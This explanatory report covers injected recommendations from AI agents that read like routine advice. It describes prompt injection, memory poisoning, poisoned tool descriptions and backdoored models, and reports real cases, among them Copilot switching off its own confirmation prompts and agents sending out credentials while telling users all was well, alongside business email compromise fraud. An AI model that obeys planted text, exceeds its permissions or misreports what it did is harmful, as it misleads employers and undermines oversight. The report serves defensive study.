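# Harmful AI agent recommendations that look like ordinary workplace advice

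## How an attacker's goal becomes an agent's advice

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside material, uses tools, and acts or advises on a user's behalf. Companies use agents for ordinary office work such as sorting email, comparing quotes, tracing software faults and answering helpdesk requests. This work requires agents to read text written by strangers, which creates a security problem. Someone who can influence what an agent reads, remembers or learned in training may cause it to pursue a goal that neither the user nor the employer chose. That goal is an *injected goal*, and any advice the agent gives because of it is an *injected recommendation*, whatever its content.

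Much of the research concerns agents that do something visibly wrong, such as emailing a confidential file to an outsider. A harder case is an agent that recommends something a competent colleague might also have recommended, such as giving a program wider access, changing suppliers, or pausing an inconvenient safeguard. The person who receives that advice may not be able to tell from the advice alone whether an attacker is behind it.

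### What an agent reads, stores and does

An agent works in a loop, which Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write down as follows. At each step *t* the model *f* picks an action

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where *p* is the user's request, *Tr* is the record of actions and results so far, and *M* is a memory that lasts from one task to the next. Suppose a user asks why a nightly report keeps failing. The agent opens the error log, reads the support tickets, recalls from memory who owns the database, and then either changes a setting or writes to the user with a suggestion. The formula also serves as a map for an attacker. The request belongs to the user, but anyone who can write into the record or the memory, or who can alter the model, has a way in.

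Siu and colleagues count a message to the user as an action, like a tool call, but the two differ for the employer. When an agent changes a setting itself, the employer can restrict the agent's account, and the log shows that the agent made the change. If the agent recommends the change instead, an employee makes it under their own name and with their own permissions. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, includes this in its top ten for agents as "human-agent trust exploitation", in which polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. According to Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, OWASP describes the agent as an untraceable "bad influence" on a human who performs the final, audited step. In one of its scenarios, a finance assistant processes a doctored supplier invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's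 account. An investigator would later find a valid approval from an authorized person.

The employee is also off guard, because people expect trouble from an unsolicited email but not from an assistant they have just given a task. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

### The ways in

The best-known route is *indirect prompt injection*, which steers an agent through text in something it reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or a PDF. Siu and colleagues define it as occurring only when the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give one and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The first condition alone would be too broad, because much legitimate work consists of doing what a document asks. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues,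 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking for the completed report to be sent to a certain address. That line is a command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but merely content if the user wanted a summary.

Planted text need not contain an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), which draws on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, describes an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The request's legitimacy depends on whether the head did approve it, which a search for hidden commands cannot establish. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) extends this idea to material that AI systems look up when they answer questions. The attacker adds one non-promotional sentence naming a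 brand to a public article, without knowing what anyone will later ask. An agent that picks up the sentence is still pursuing the user's aim, but with material the attacker chose. The difference between a planted goal and a planted fact is small, and it does not make the person taking the advice any better off.

*Memory poisoning* means planting a false or biased entry in what an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three stages: a document causes the assistant to write the entry, a later conversation causes the assistant to retrieve it, and the assistant relies on it. The attacker needs no access to the memory and is absent when the entry takes effect. Across six models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted entries about preferences and beliefs got through all three stages in 41% to 74%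 of test conversations on a related subject, and in at most 1% of conversations on an unrelated one. In the same study, entries worked best when they resembled useful context, such as a preference or a workflow rule, and commercial manipulation was among the easiest aims to plant. Microsoft's security team has reported planted recommendations of this kind outside the laboratory. The entry can also arrive through a tool. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the attacker tampers with a tool's output in one session and leaves the user's requests and all later outputs alone.

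Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions, the plain prose an agent reads when choosing among tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the agent loads these descriptions when it registers a tool and treats any instruction in them as part of the specification, as *MCP-DPT* (2026) explains. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a doctored description can make the agent favour one tool over legitimate alternatives without human reviewers noticing anything odd. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) ran 60 trials on each of three models using a public collection of poisoned descriptions, and the agent made the decision the attacker wanted in 37% to 48% of them.

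Finally, an attacker can alter the model. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) trained a model on poisoned examples until it recommended one named restaurant chain whenever someone asked about fast food, while otherwise behaving normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies models with a "secret loyalty", which covertly advance one party's interests while appearing to operate normally. It cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour during training. An employer can read every email, memory entry and tool description the agent saw and find no sign of the attack, because the attacker changed the model itself.

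### Three matched pairs

Three invented examples show how little the advice may reveal. The first involves a service account, which is a login that a program uses. It is a *permission expansion*, a recommendation to give a person, program or agent more access than it has. The supplier example is *vendor switching*, a recommendation to move business, payments or software dependencies elsewhere. The login example concerns a *security control*, which is a safeguard such as an alert or a required approval. The control in this example is a second login factor, the code or device that a user needs besides a password.

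| The advice, word for word the same | Why an honest agent gives it | Why a steered agent gives it |
|---|---|---|
| "Give the reporting service account read access to the whole customer database. The nightly report keeps failing on tables it cannot open." | The error log shows the failures, and wider access would end them. | Someone who has stolen the account's password wrote one of the support tickets the agent read, in order to steer it towards wider access. |
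| "Move the packaging contract to Supplier B at renewal. Its quote is 8% lower and it delivers weekly." | The agent compared three quotes, and this one came out best. | A brochure the agent summarised months ago planted a memory entry in Supplier B's favour. |
| "Turn off the second login factor for warehouse staff until the new handsets arrive. People are locked out at every shift change." | Helpdesk records show the lockouts. | The author of a helpdesk tool holds stolen warehouse passwords and wrote the tool's description to steer the agent towards dropping login checks. |

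The report does fail, Supplier B is cheaper, and the warehouse staff are locked out. An employee who checks these claims will find that they are true and, if anything, trust the advice more. The advice differs from ordinary advice only in why the agent gave it. Siu and colleagues treat security as a relation between an action and its context, so even when two runs produce the same action from the same content, only one may be a violation. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) concludes that measuring only the action in tests misdefines the problem.

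*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the supplier example. The seller controlled only the text attached to its own product. It could not change the product's published facts, see the user's data or gain any permission. The text it planted contained only general directions, and the agent, which was allowed to read the user's requirements, worked out why the product suited that particular user. In one simulated environment, GPT-5 was the agent and six models, including GPT-5, took turns as the user. The agent recommended the seller's product in an average of 99.8% of runs. Without the planted directions, it still recommended the same product in 43%.

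The disguise limits the attacker to requests that the occasion could justify, so the request in the service-account example has to wait until a report fails. Wang and colleagues also saw this limit when they showed simulated users proposals built around the wrong configuration, and the users rejected every one. Real employees may well read less carefully than the simulated users did.

### Honest mistakes and crude injections

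An agent can also recommend opening the whole database because it misread the log. That advice may do as much harm as the injected version, but no attacker caused it. An injected recommendation may also be good advice, since Supplier B might be the best choice on any fair comparison. Checking whether advice is bad is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether it was injected, and vice versa.

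Experimenters can check whether planted text caused an agent's error by running the task again without that text. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *On Task, Off Track* and discard any error the model also made in the run without it. An employer would find this comparison harder, because it requires knowing which of the agent's many inputs to leave out.

Injections at the other extreme ask for something plainly unrelated to the user's task. Gong and colleagues imagine an assistant that turns planning notes into an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m. A crude attacker tells it to drop the announcement and print a slogan. A subtler one asks for the same announcement with the time changed to 11. They counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, and the subtler kind succeeded more often against all seven models they tested. Even against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model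 trained specifically to resist injection, 36.7% of attacks that sought a plausible but wrong result succeeded, compared with 3.2% of a standard set of crude attacks. The program that wrote the subtle attacks had a correct answer to work from, which an outsider might lack, and most of the attacks aimed to alter facts or leak information, not to change advice. Even so, a model's resistance to crude injections is weak evidence that it would resist the three examples above.

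### Nine dimensions of prompt injection

Chang and colleagues classify indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They consider the planted instruction together with the user's task and the system's rules, so the same words can fall into different categories in different settings. The scheme does not cover attacks that alter the model itself.

| Dimension | The two categories | Injected versions of the three examples |
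|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | Untrusted for an outsider's ticket; often trusted for a stored memory or an installed tool |
| Fragmentation | One planted text or several | One |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Either |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding | Either |
| Conditionality | Unconditional, or tied to a stated condition | Either |
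| Agent state modification | Leaves stored state alone, or changes it | The supplier example changes memory |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | On-topic when the advice appears |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Only content |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts the user's task or preserves it | Depends on what the user asked for |

Whether an injection is on-topic matters most here. An on-topic injection is meant to cause an unauthorised change to the information or actions in the user's task. Chang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an invoice summarised. Replacing the summary with an advertisement is off-topic, while reporting a lower total is on-topic. Restricting an agent to a fixed plan can stop some off-topic requests, but it does little against a false total because the plan already includes reporting a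 total.

An injection is harder to detect when it changes only what the agent recommends. Chang and colleagues treat the agent's final answer as an action, so such an injection leaves the sequence of actions intact. If the agent also completes the user's task correctly, for example by summarising the helpdesk tickets accurately and then adding the suggestion about the second login factor, the injection evades both checks on actions and checks on whether the task was completed. If the user asked for a recommendation, a skewed one counts as disrupting the task, but the user still sees a finished answer.

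Chang and colleagues tested whether such properties matter in practice on 40 office tasks with planted instructions from AgentDojo, a standard test set. None of the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna. When they rewrote each injection to be on-topic, conditional and content-only, seven of the 40 (17.5%) succeeded. The rewriting changed all three properties at once, so the rise can't be attributed to topic alone. The boundary of a topic is also not always clear. Chang and colleagues count booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, and they leave companies to draw finer lines for their own work. A planted memory can also go from off-topic to on-topic over time. The brochure's text about Supplier B is irrelevant to the summary the user wanted that day, but it bears directly on the contract renewal months later.

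### Candidate signals

A *signal* is any observable fact that is more common with injected recommendations than with honest ones, and the higher the ratio between the two rates, the stronger the signal. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a recommendation of the seller's product was a weak signal because it appeared in 99.8% of steered runs and 43% of honest ones, a ratio of about 2.3. If one recommendation in a hundred were injected (the *base rate*), seeing that product recommended would raise the probability of an injection from 1% to roughly 2.3%, which is too low for a purchasing department to act on.

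Better candidates fall into six groups. *Wording* covers the text of the advice and of the material behind it, including urgency, flattery or phrases typical of planted commands. The matched pairs use the same wording for the advice, so only the source material could contain such signs. The model's *internal state*, the numerical activity inside it as it reads and writes, might differ even where the words do not, and Pulipaka and colleagues found traces of planted memory instructions there. *Origin*, or *provenance*, is the record of which sources a recommendation came from and who controls them. If the system kept this record in the service-account example, it would lead to a ticket from someone who had no legitimate reason to write one.

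*Authority* concerns whether the source had any right to steer the agent, and whether the advice stays within the *delegation*, meaning what the user has authorised the agent to do and within what limits. A genuine colleague can exceed their authority, and a trusted source can carry an attacker's text, so knowing where advice came from does not establish that it was authorised. Checking *fit with the task* exposes crude injections, but all three examples were built to pass that test. *Consequences* include who gains from the advice, how much damage it could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Turning off the second login factor exposes the warehouse accounts equally whether the agent was honest or steered. An employer can therefore infer little about the agent's motive from the size of the danger, but can use it to decide which advice to check.

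## Cases found in deployed assistants

The clearest real-world attempts to steer an assistant's advice come from ordinary companies promoting themselves. Reports about access and security controls describe flaws that researchers found and reported, or an attack that a company staged on its own staff. These reports mostly show what a product would have let an attacker do, rather than what people have done.

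### Vendor switching through a summary button

Many websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies use these buttons to plant a recommendation of themselves in the reader's assistant, a practice it calls *AI recommendation poisoning*. It works in four steps.

1. Most major assistants accept web links that have a request already written into them. The company puts such a link behind the button. The request asks for a summary of the page and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
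2. The reader clicks, and the assistant opens and runs the request as if the reader had typed it.
3. The reader gets the summary. If the assistant also obeys the second half of the request, it stores the entry among the reader's real preferences.
4. Weeks later the reader asks a related question. The assistant retrieves the entry and favours the company.

Microsoft demonstrated the first three steps with a made-up website, which then appeared in the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. In its invented example of the fourth step, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, the finance chief asks an assistant to research cloud providers and commits millions to a contract with the one it strongly recommends.

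The evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the first step. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Several came from health and finance sites, and one came from a security vendor. Most of the examples Microsoft published were instructions to treat the company as an authority on some subject, but the most aggressive prompts put whole paragraphs of sales copy into memory. The companies needed little skill, because free code and website plugins, advertised by their makers as a way to "build presence in AI memory", build the buttons for them.

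The figure of 50 is the number of different prompts. Microsoft published no totals for clicks, stored entries or changed purchases. It said that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft gives its customers a search that lists employees who clicked such links, but this can only show that the second step, the click, took place. Measuring the later steps would require inspecting users' stored memories and comparing the assistant's advice with and without the entry. Pulipaka and colleagues followed planted entries through to later answers in the laboratory, but they planted those entries through documents, so their success rates may not hold for these links.

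Every prompt contained wording about the future, such as a request to remember something or to use it in later conversations. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for these words. The search takes little effort and is probably worth running, but the words appear in the link, so they don't help someone who sees only the advice weeks later. The pattern also partly reflects the researchers' search method, because they were looking for prompts aimed at memory. They would not have counted a link that slipped a flattering claim into the summary without asking the assistant to store it.

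Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and supply references. This could expose the planted entry if the assistant cites it, but if the company has real merits, the assistant may list those instead.

### Where marketing becomes an attack

Every case Microsoft found involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. A web page that praises its owner's product is ordinary marketing, even when an assistant reads it. Microsoft objects to the summary buttons because they put an instruction in the assistant's memory without the user's clear awareness or informed consent. The instruction stays there, and the assistant later treats it as the user's own preference. Microsoft compares the buttons to adware, which is software that shows people advertisements they did not ask for, and to the manipulation of search results.

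The last point seems the most important. An assistant can discount a supplier's claim about itself, but it has good reason to follow a preference its user has stated. A button labelled "Summarise this page and tell my assistant to trust us" would write the same entry to memory, but it would be hard to call that an attack because the reader agreed to it. The real buttons also hide the instruction only partly, since a reader who hovers over one can see the whole link. Some of the marketing staff who installed them may not have thought of them as deceptive.

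For an employer, the companies' intentions matter less than the result, which is an assistant with an injected goal. Because the companies are real businesses, a purchasing department can't detect the problem through the usual check that a new supplier is genuine. If respectable firms are willing to plant recommendations, injected supplier advice could also be much more common than the number of criminals would suggest.

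Criminals might benefit from the practice too. Microsoft notes that many of these websites have comments and forum posts. An assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there.

### An advertisement in an agent's standing instructions

A company can also promote itself through the files that tell an agent how to behave. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a case that the security company Check Point found in November 2026. It involves Haiou, a free bundle of files that people install to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ignore its safety restrictions. The bundle also changes Codex's global instructions so that even "hello" produces an advertisement for an AI gateway, a service that passes requests between an application and an AI provider. Check Point calls this "prompt adware".

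Check Point thinks the bundle's author gives it away to find customers for the gateway, a paid service, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026). OpenAI does not officially offer Codex in mainland China, so the likely customers are people there who want to use Western coding assistants. Between 10 July and early November, 403 users of the code-sharing site GitHub bookmarked Haiou and 77 copied it to their own accounts. These figures don't count installations, which could be higher or lower. The bundle also comes inside Codex-X, a graphical tool for configuring Codex, so some people may have got it without looking for it.

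Check Point observed little harm. It found no indication that the gateway is malicious and did not see Haiou steal anything. When it tested the same instruction on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent recognised the injection and refused to follow it.

An advertisement in reply to "hello" is also easy to notice, because it has nothing to do with the user's task. Drimel warns that the same mechanism could bias technical advice without the user's knowledge. If the instruction had stayed inactive until a developer asked how to cut the team's spending on AI, a recommendation to try a cheaper gateway would have looked like ordinary advice to switch vendors, with a plausible reason. The choice of gateway matters because all of a team's requests pass through it. Drimel cites academic research on other gateways that intercepted user data, exposed cloud access keys and, in some cases,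 inserted their own tool calls.

Some people who plant text for agents are not selling a service. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In most office tasks, an unrequested cryptocurrency payment would be much more noticeable than a change of supplier.

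### Agents that switched off their own controls

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside editors such as Microsoft's VS Code. In 2025 it asked developers to confirm sensitive actions, such as running a command, but one line in a project's settings file turned off all of these confirmations. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed that the agent could write to that file without asking. An attacker could therefore plant text in a source file, a web page or a bug report that led Copilot to turn off the confirmations and then run any commands the attacker wanted.

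GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains why the developer's review did not prevent this. The editor showed each change and let the developer keep or undo it, but it had already saved the change to disk. Any program watching the file would pick up the new setting before the developer answered. A GitHub researcher used this weakness to launch a program on the test machine before anyone could respond.

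In another of the researcher's tests, planted text caused the agent to send a secret access token to an outside website. The text also specified a reassuring reply to the user. Employers therefore cannot rely on an agent to tell them whether anything unusual happened during a task.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied some weeks later that it already knew of the problem, and fixed it in August. At least one other researcher had reported it independently. The public record of the flaw, the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-53773 with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under "exploitation" on 13 August, one day after the record appeared, so the entry is little evidence of what attackers did later. GitHub has since stopped the agent from editing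 files outside the project folder, and announced that the editor would require confirmation before changes to sensitive files such as settings.

Claude Code had a related weakness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports the company received between mid-2025 and January 2026 of flaws that let code run before the user had consented. In the most direct case, an attacker could add a settings file to a shared project. When a developer downloaded the project to review a colleague's changes, the attacker's command ran before Claude Code asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read such settings until the developer has agreed to trust the folder.

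In these cases the attacker did not have to persuade anyone, because the software itself skipped or removed the safeguard. Now that the makers have blocked these methods, an attacker might instead try to get the agent to recommend that the user skip or remove it. Anthropic's usage data suggest that such advice would sound ordinary. Users approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did. Many honest colleagues would call the prompts a nuisance, so advice to turn them off is only weak evidence of an attack.

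A more useful difference is what replaces the permission prompts. Anthropic itself cut their number by 84%, but did so by adding a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. When an agent recommends dropping a control, an employer can check whether anything else will do the same job. This check would not reveal the agent's motive, but it would catch some dangerous advice, whether the agent is honest or has been steered.

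### A routine request that gave away access

The closest case to permission expansion comes from an exercise. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration, asking for help running something and supplying a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one of the setup steps was to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then reran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

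Those 25 attempts all reran one prompt after a person had already fallen for the email. The 96% therefore measures how reliably the agent obeyed that prompt, not how many employees would paste it. The exercise describes only one employee, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work on people.

Anthropic explained that its defences inside the model rely on what the user seems to want, and here the user had supplied the instruction. It concluded that there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch", and added that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. The summary buttons exploit the same gap. In both cases, a system that labels text by its source would label the attacker's words as the user's own request, which is technically correct. The system would also need information about who wrote the words before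 the user passed them on.

According to Anthropic, the only defence that holds in this situation is to restrict the agent's environment so that it cannot reach the credentials file or send the outgoing message, whatever the reason for the message. These restrictions work well when the agent carries out the theft itself. They would be less effective if the agent had advised the employee to give an outside tool access to the credentials, because the employee could grant that access from their own account.

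In a second case, an outsider told Anthropic about an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload other files from the user's folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic. Legitimate and malicious uploads went to the same destination, so only the account holder's identity could distinguish them. Anthropic's repaired filter instead checks whether the request carries the credential issued to that particular session.

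### What case reports leave out

None of these accounts describes a company that changed suppliers, widened access or dropped a safeguard because a steered agent advised it. Such cases may be rare, or people may not have recognised them, but the reports don't show which.

These cases don't show how often the problem occurs, because they have no denominator. Microsoft counted 50 prompts without saying how many links it reviewed, and a count of links in email misses buttons that nobody emailed and memories planted through documents. Public records of software flaws don't show frequency either. They list weaknesses whether or not anyone has attacked them, and their wording may hide their relevance here. The Copilot record uses the term "command injection" and does not mention that the agent could switch off its own approval prompts, so someone searching the catalogue for disabled controls could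 easily miss it.

The reports also contain little information about how often attacks work in practice. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw usually chooses the conditions and may try several versions before one succeeds. Rehberger noted that his attack became less reliable when he made the planted instructions invisible. A company that finds planted links usually can't see whether they worked.

Unnoticed cases are the hardest problem. Anthropic says that after a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call" (a normal request between programs). The log would show even less for an injected recommendation, because the agent only wrote a message and an employee acted on it.

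Even a developer with full records can overlook an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents from tests of its models' hacking abilities, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. These incidents did not involve injection. The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a further set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that one only in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An employer searching for injected recommendations would lack a fairly concrete sign like internet access to look for, because the injected message could be a sensible suggestion about a supplier.

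The known cases are likely to be cruder than the unknown ones, because crude attacks are easier to detect. Microsoft could search for telltale words in the links, and Haiou answered greetings with an advertisement.

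## Business email compromise: cases, losses and countermeasures

Criminals disguised harmful requests as routine office work long before companies used AI agents. In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to get someone to send money or change payment details. The message often has no malicious link or attachment, and it asks for something the recipient does regularly, such as paying an invoice. Many of these frauds have known victims and losses, and a court or regulator has described what happened, unlike the incidents in deployed assistants.

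### Losses and complaints

According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud cost more. Business email compromise accounted for about 2.5% of complaints but 15% of losses.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
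|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Bank transfers made up 86% of the payments victims reported to the FBI. The totals include some private individuals, such as home buyers who sent a deposit to someone posing as a lawyer.

These figures cover only what people chose to report. They leave out companies that absorb a loss without reporting it and employees who refuse a suspicious request and so have no loss to claim. The FBI therefore can't say how many attempts fail or what share of requests are fraudulent. It also gives each complaint a single crime type, so if a criminal used a false email to gain access instead of money, the case may appear under data breaches or ransomware.

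The count of frauds involving AI is even less complete. Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million, but the recipient of a well-written email can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote it. The FBI has no separate category for people who lost money by following their own assistant's advice.

### A false supplier and a real debt

Between about 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, tricked two American internet companies into sending him more than $120 million. Prosecutors did not name the companies, but Roberts (2017) identified them in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam*, and both companies confirmed it. CyberScoop, a security news site, put the losses at $99 million for Facebook and $23 million for Google.

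Both companies bought servers from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the manufacturer's name and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees and agents of the two companies then received emails from accounts that looked like those of Quanta's staff, with instructions to send money they owed for genuine goods to the new bank accounts. After they paid, he quickly moved the money to other banks around the world.

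The victims saw a familiar supplier, a debt they really owed and an ordinary payment instruction. As with the invented recommendation to switch to Supplier B, anyone who checked the stated facts would have found most of them true. The only false one was who owned the bank account. Prosecutors did not describe the companies' payment procedures, but whatever checks existed did not stop the payments for about two years. The obvious missing check is a call to Quanta on a phone number the companies already had.

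Rimasauskas also had to explain the large transfers to banks. He arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters, with false signatures and company stamps that appeared to come from the victims. Such papers are poor evidence because they come from the person whose story they support. An independent check of the false supplier might have revealed more. In *Lithuanian accused of stealing $100m through Latvian company*, Latvia's public broadcaster LSM traced the supplier's registered address to an apartment building in Daugavpils.

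A source told Roberts that the fraud came to light when Facebook asked prosecutors to help recover its money. Google said it had detected the fraud itself and promptly alerted the authorities, but another of Roberts's sources said investigators learned of Google's loss while looking into the case. Neither company explained publicly what first made someone suspicious. Both said they had recovered most or all of the money. A judge sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison.

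This is the fraud that most resembles vendor switching. If an agent had read the false emails and advised the accounts department to update Quanta's bank details, it would have been recommending that the company move its payments to another supplier, even though the name on the invoice stayed the same.

### Nine companies that paid

In October 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, published an investigation of nine companies that had fallen for such emails. The Journal of Accountancy's *SEC issues cyberfraud alert* reports that the companies lost nearly $100 million in total. Each lost at least $1 million and recovered little of it, according to Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*.

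Some of the criminals posed as executives and others as suppliers. Audit Analytics' *SEC Registrants with Poor Cyber Controls* reports that the fake executive email addresses closely resembled the real ones. In the most expensive case, someone posing as an employee's superior kept requesting wire transfers. The company made 14 over several weeks, totaling more than $45 million, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2018). That is almost half of what all nine companies lost.

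The last of those payment requests would have looked more routine than the first, since the company had already approved 13 like it. Past approvals therefore give little reassurance if nobody checked the first one. The company could have contacted the real executive through another channel before each of the 14 payments, and reaching the executive once would probably have ended the fraud.

Some of the nine frauds continued for months, and the companies learned of them only when police or other outsiders stepped in, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. A company's records of confirmed frauds can therefore be incomplete.

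The SEC took no enforcement action against the nine companies, but it warned public companies to consider whether their internal accounting controls (the rules for who may move money and on what evidence) were adequate against such fraud. WilmerHale's *SEC Cautions Issuers to Consider Cyber Threats* (2018) reports that the nine companies responded to their losses by strengthening several controls, including how they authorised payments.

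### Requests for access and login resets

Criminals also seek access through deceptive app-consent requests. They create an application with a plausible name and ask an employee to let it read the employee's email or files. If the employee agrees, the email provider issues the application a token, a digital key that works without the employee's password. This attack closely matches permission expansion, because the employee grants a real permission through a genuine consent screen.

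Legitimate software makes the same kind of request. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) describes BEC-Guard, a fraud detector that requests an administrator's approval to access every mailbox in the company so it can learn from old email who normally writes to whom. A criminal could describe a malicious application as an email security product and request the same access for the same stated reason. To tell the two apart, the administrator would need to know who runs the application and whether anyone at the company ordered it.

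Disabling a security control can look like a routine helpdesk reset. Employees lose phones and forget passwords, so helpdesk staff regularly remove a login factor and set up a new one. If the caller is an impostor, the reset removes the real employee's login factor and gives the impostor control of the new one.

Clorox, the American bleach maker, alleges that this happened in August 2023. It sued Cognizant for $380 million on 22 July 2025, according to *Clorox's $380M Suit Says Cognizant Gave Hackers Passwords* (Atkins, 2025). Cognizant had run Clorox's helpdesk for a decade. Clorox makes the following allegations, which Cognizant disputes.

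1. An impostor rang the helpdesk twice in one day, posing as the same employee both times. In the second call, the impostor complained of trouble with the company's remote network, according to Business Today's *Clorox blames Cognizant for cyberattack, sues for $380M* (2025).
2. Helpdesk staff handed over passwords and reset login factors without properly checking who was calling. They also changed the phone number that received login codes by text, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025).
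3. The attackers entered the network, disabled security tools and copied sensitive files. Clorox shut down its systems, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand for weeks, as TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* recounts.

The helpdesk staff allegedly received a routine request from a caller who seemed to be an employee unable to log in. Clorox says its rules required staff to verify the caller through an internal identity system called MyID and to notify the relevant people after any reset, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel. The notice could have exposed an impostor even if the identity check had failed, because the real employee would have known that they had not asked for a reset.

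Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and blamed Clorox's own security (Benzinga, *Clorox Claims Cognizant Handed Credentials to Hacker, Ignored Security Protocols*). Clorox says it has recordings of the calls, so the court may be able to establish what the staff asked. The recordings would not show whether better security elsewhere in the network would have contained the damage.

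### Detecting fraud when the text looks normal

An email filter that searches for suspicious links or attachments will miss many of these frauds. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) notes that fraudulent emails can contain neither and often imitate a company's internal language. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) gives an example that nobody could classify without also knowing who the sender and recipient were and whether they had written to each other before.

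BEC-Guard uses this kind of history. Cidon and colleagues, most of them at the security company Barracuda Networks, began with a year of email from 1,500 organisations. In a sample of 3,000 attacks, 47% asked for a wire transfer and about 60% contained no link. About 12% began by asking only whether the recipient was free to help, and the criminal usually asked for money once the recipient replied.

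The detector works in two stages. The header stage counts how often the sender's name and email address have appeared together in the company's past email, and checks whether replies would go to a different address. An employee's name with an unfamiliar address is suspicious, but less so if the name is common, because a stranger may share it. The detector also accounts for services such as LinkedIn, which legitimately send messages in employees' names.

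If the header stage finds a possible impersonation, the content stage examines the message itself. It gives more weight to words that are frequent in the message but rare in email generally, then compares the result with known frauds. The ten most typical phrases in the frauds all suggested urgency. If the message has a link, the detector considers how popular the website is and how recently it was registered.

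Cidon and colleagues tested the detector on emails from June 2018. Their dataset contained 200 million messages from several hundred organisations, including 4,221 attacks they had identified. They used half the data for training and half for testing.

| Result | Header stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Identified attacks that the detector caught | 100% | 96.9% |
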